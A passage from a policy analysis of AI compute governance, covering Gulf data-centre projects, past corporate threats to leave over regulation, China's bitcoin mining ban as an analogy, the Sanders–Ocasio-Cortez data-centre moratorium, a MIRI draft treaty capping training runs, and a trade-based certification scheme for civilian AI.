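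Gulf publications drew opposite conclusions. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, argued that the turmoil at Nvidia and uncertainty about American policy could give the region's own technology companies an advantage. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) described an added risk to $153 billion of planned projects. MEED's reading seems better for the near term, because the largest Gulf projects depend on American tenants. But a tax on companies that "build" abroad might not apply to OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, where G42 is responsible for construction and will probably own the chips.

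The war is another reason for American companies to hesitate. The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers interrupted services at Emirates NBD and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, according to Inside Telecom's *Trump Wants Big Tech to Build AI Infrastructure in GCC War Zones*. A company whose neighbors in Virginia complain about its data center may decide that the risk of attack in the Gulf is worse.

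Technology companies have often threatened to leave over new laws, and they have usually stayed. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave, and it has since opened offices in several EU cities. In January 2021 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia over a law that would make it pay news publishers. The government softened the law, and Google stayed and signed deals with publishers. Meta carried out a similar threat in Canada in August 2023, when it removed news from Facebook and Instagram, but it kept both services running there.

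California's fight over its AI safety bill SB 1047 is a closer comparison. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, so the warning was never tested. The milder SB 53 became law a year later without any visible wave of departures.

All of these laws put conditions on a business that could continue, so China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining is a better guide to a real prohibition. Miners run specialized chips around the clock, need few staff and can sell their coins anywhere. The crackdown began in May, and by early July the Bitcoin network's total computing power had fallen by about half. Miners shipped machines abroad, and by August the United States had more than a third of the world's mining and Kazakhstan nearly a fifth, according to estimates by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative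 Finance. The network's computing power had recovered by December.

By that autumn, about a fifth of the world's mining was secretly taking place in China again. In January 2022 Kazakhstan cut off power to its miners when its grid ran short, so the haven proved unreliable within a year. China was also the main source of mining machines, but it let its manufacturers keep selling them to miners abroad. A banned training run would probably move about as easily if Nvidia kept selling chips to developers who moved abroad.

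### Proposals for countries that stay outside

The data-center bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban exports of AI chips and similar hardware to any country, including China, that lacks protections like those the bill demands of the United States, according to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*. A country would need laws against AI's dangers to humanity, including existential ones, and laws to protect workers and the environment. The test applies to the country receiving the chips, so passing such laws in the United States would not lift the ban for other countries. VTDigger (2026) could suggest otherwise, because it loosely describes the measure as a ban on exports to other countries until protections are in place.

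The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia would all fail that test today, and American companies' own data centers in those countries would presumably lose their supply too. But the bill doesn't ban any training. Its moratorium covers "the construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, and would last until another law expressly ended it. A laboratory could still train a successor model in its existing American data centers the day after the moratorium began.

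Critics in both parties say a moratorium would put the United States at a disadvantage. TBPN Digest's *Sanders and AOC introduce bill to halt all new data center construction* (2026), a summary from a technology talk show, predicts that investment would go to allies such as Canada and Australia while competitors built freely. The export condition makes a move to either ally harder, because neither has a comprehensive AI law and so neither could count on American chips. It doesn't address competition from China, which makes its own chips. A host government could also try to meet the condition by passing a vague safety law and enforcing it badly. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported in March that the bill was unlikely to advance in either chamber.

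The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues goes much further. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and above 10²³ for further training of existing models. Runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days.

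Because it is difficult to prove what a run is for, the draft usefully presumes that anyone who breaks the limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore wouldn't have to show that AI systems had done the research. The draft also bans research that could lead to superintelligence, because better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability, by about a factor of three each year according to the estimate it cites.

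Only members of the agreement could own or operate AI chips that might, without supervision, lead to superintelligence. Countries that stayed out would be denied such chips and could face sanctions, and members could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means. The UAE would have a difficult choice. If it joined, it could not train another K2-Horizon flagship, because that model took about 2.5×10²⁴ operations, more than the agreement would allow. It would also be joining an agreement whose governing council would at first include only the United States and China. If it stayed out, it would lose its chip supply and its campus might become a target.

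The best objection is the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which the draft is modeled. Nearly every country has joined it, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea built them after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this and say that even one superintelligence outside the agreement would be intolerable. A country that already had chips could also break the limit quickly. A training run on the 100,000 chips that fit in the two Abu Dhabi buildings could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in under three hours, though training a dangerous model would probably take much longer.

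They reply that members would have to help stop such projects, or at least not obstruct the effort, which is more than the nuclear treaty requires. They believe that good monitoring and the political will to enforce the rules would be enough, even if existing chips remained in use. They admit that the political will doesn't exist yet and propose starting with smaller steps, such as transparency measures. Their reply would be reasonable if Washington and Beijing were both badly frightened, but the talks in Shenzhen suggest that they aren't.

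*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade to enforce AI standards. A new international organization would certify countries whose AI regulation met common standards. Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them chips. A country might have to enforce both measures to keep its own certificate. This requirement would give each country a reason to enforce them, whereas governments usually hope others will bear the cost of sanctions.

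The paper sketches a scheme that would license models trained with more than a set amount of computation (for example, 10²⁴ operations), the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about a thousand chips. Under this scheme, an operator in Johor could not rent to an unlicensed company or project, and would have to report customers that trained frontier models. The organization could also handle technical monitoring for governments that lack the means. That might suit Malaysia, whose trade minister says the authorities don't have proper records of who has the chips.

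There is evidence that this kind of pressure works on the Gulf. One of the paper's models is the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. It put the UAE on its "grey list" in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the government strengthened its enforcement.

The plan proposed by Trager and colleagues covers only civilian AI. It exempts systems built under a government's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defense or intelligence, so an Emirati ministry could give its training project a military purpose and avoid the licences. An import ban would also do little against a model that its owner never sold. Trager and colleagues defend the civilian focus by arguing that private companies do most frontier development and that arms control will take longer, and they hope civilian rules can serve as a trial for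 military ones. They also concede that, under the stricter version of their plan, if one large market left, others might follow, and the certificate would lose much of its value.
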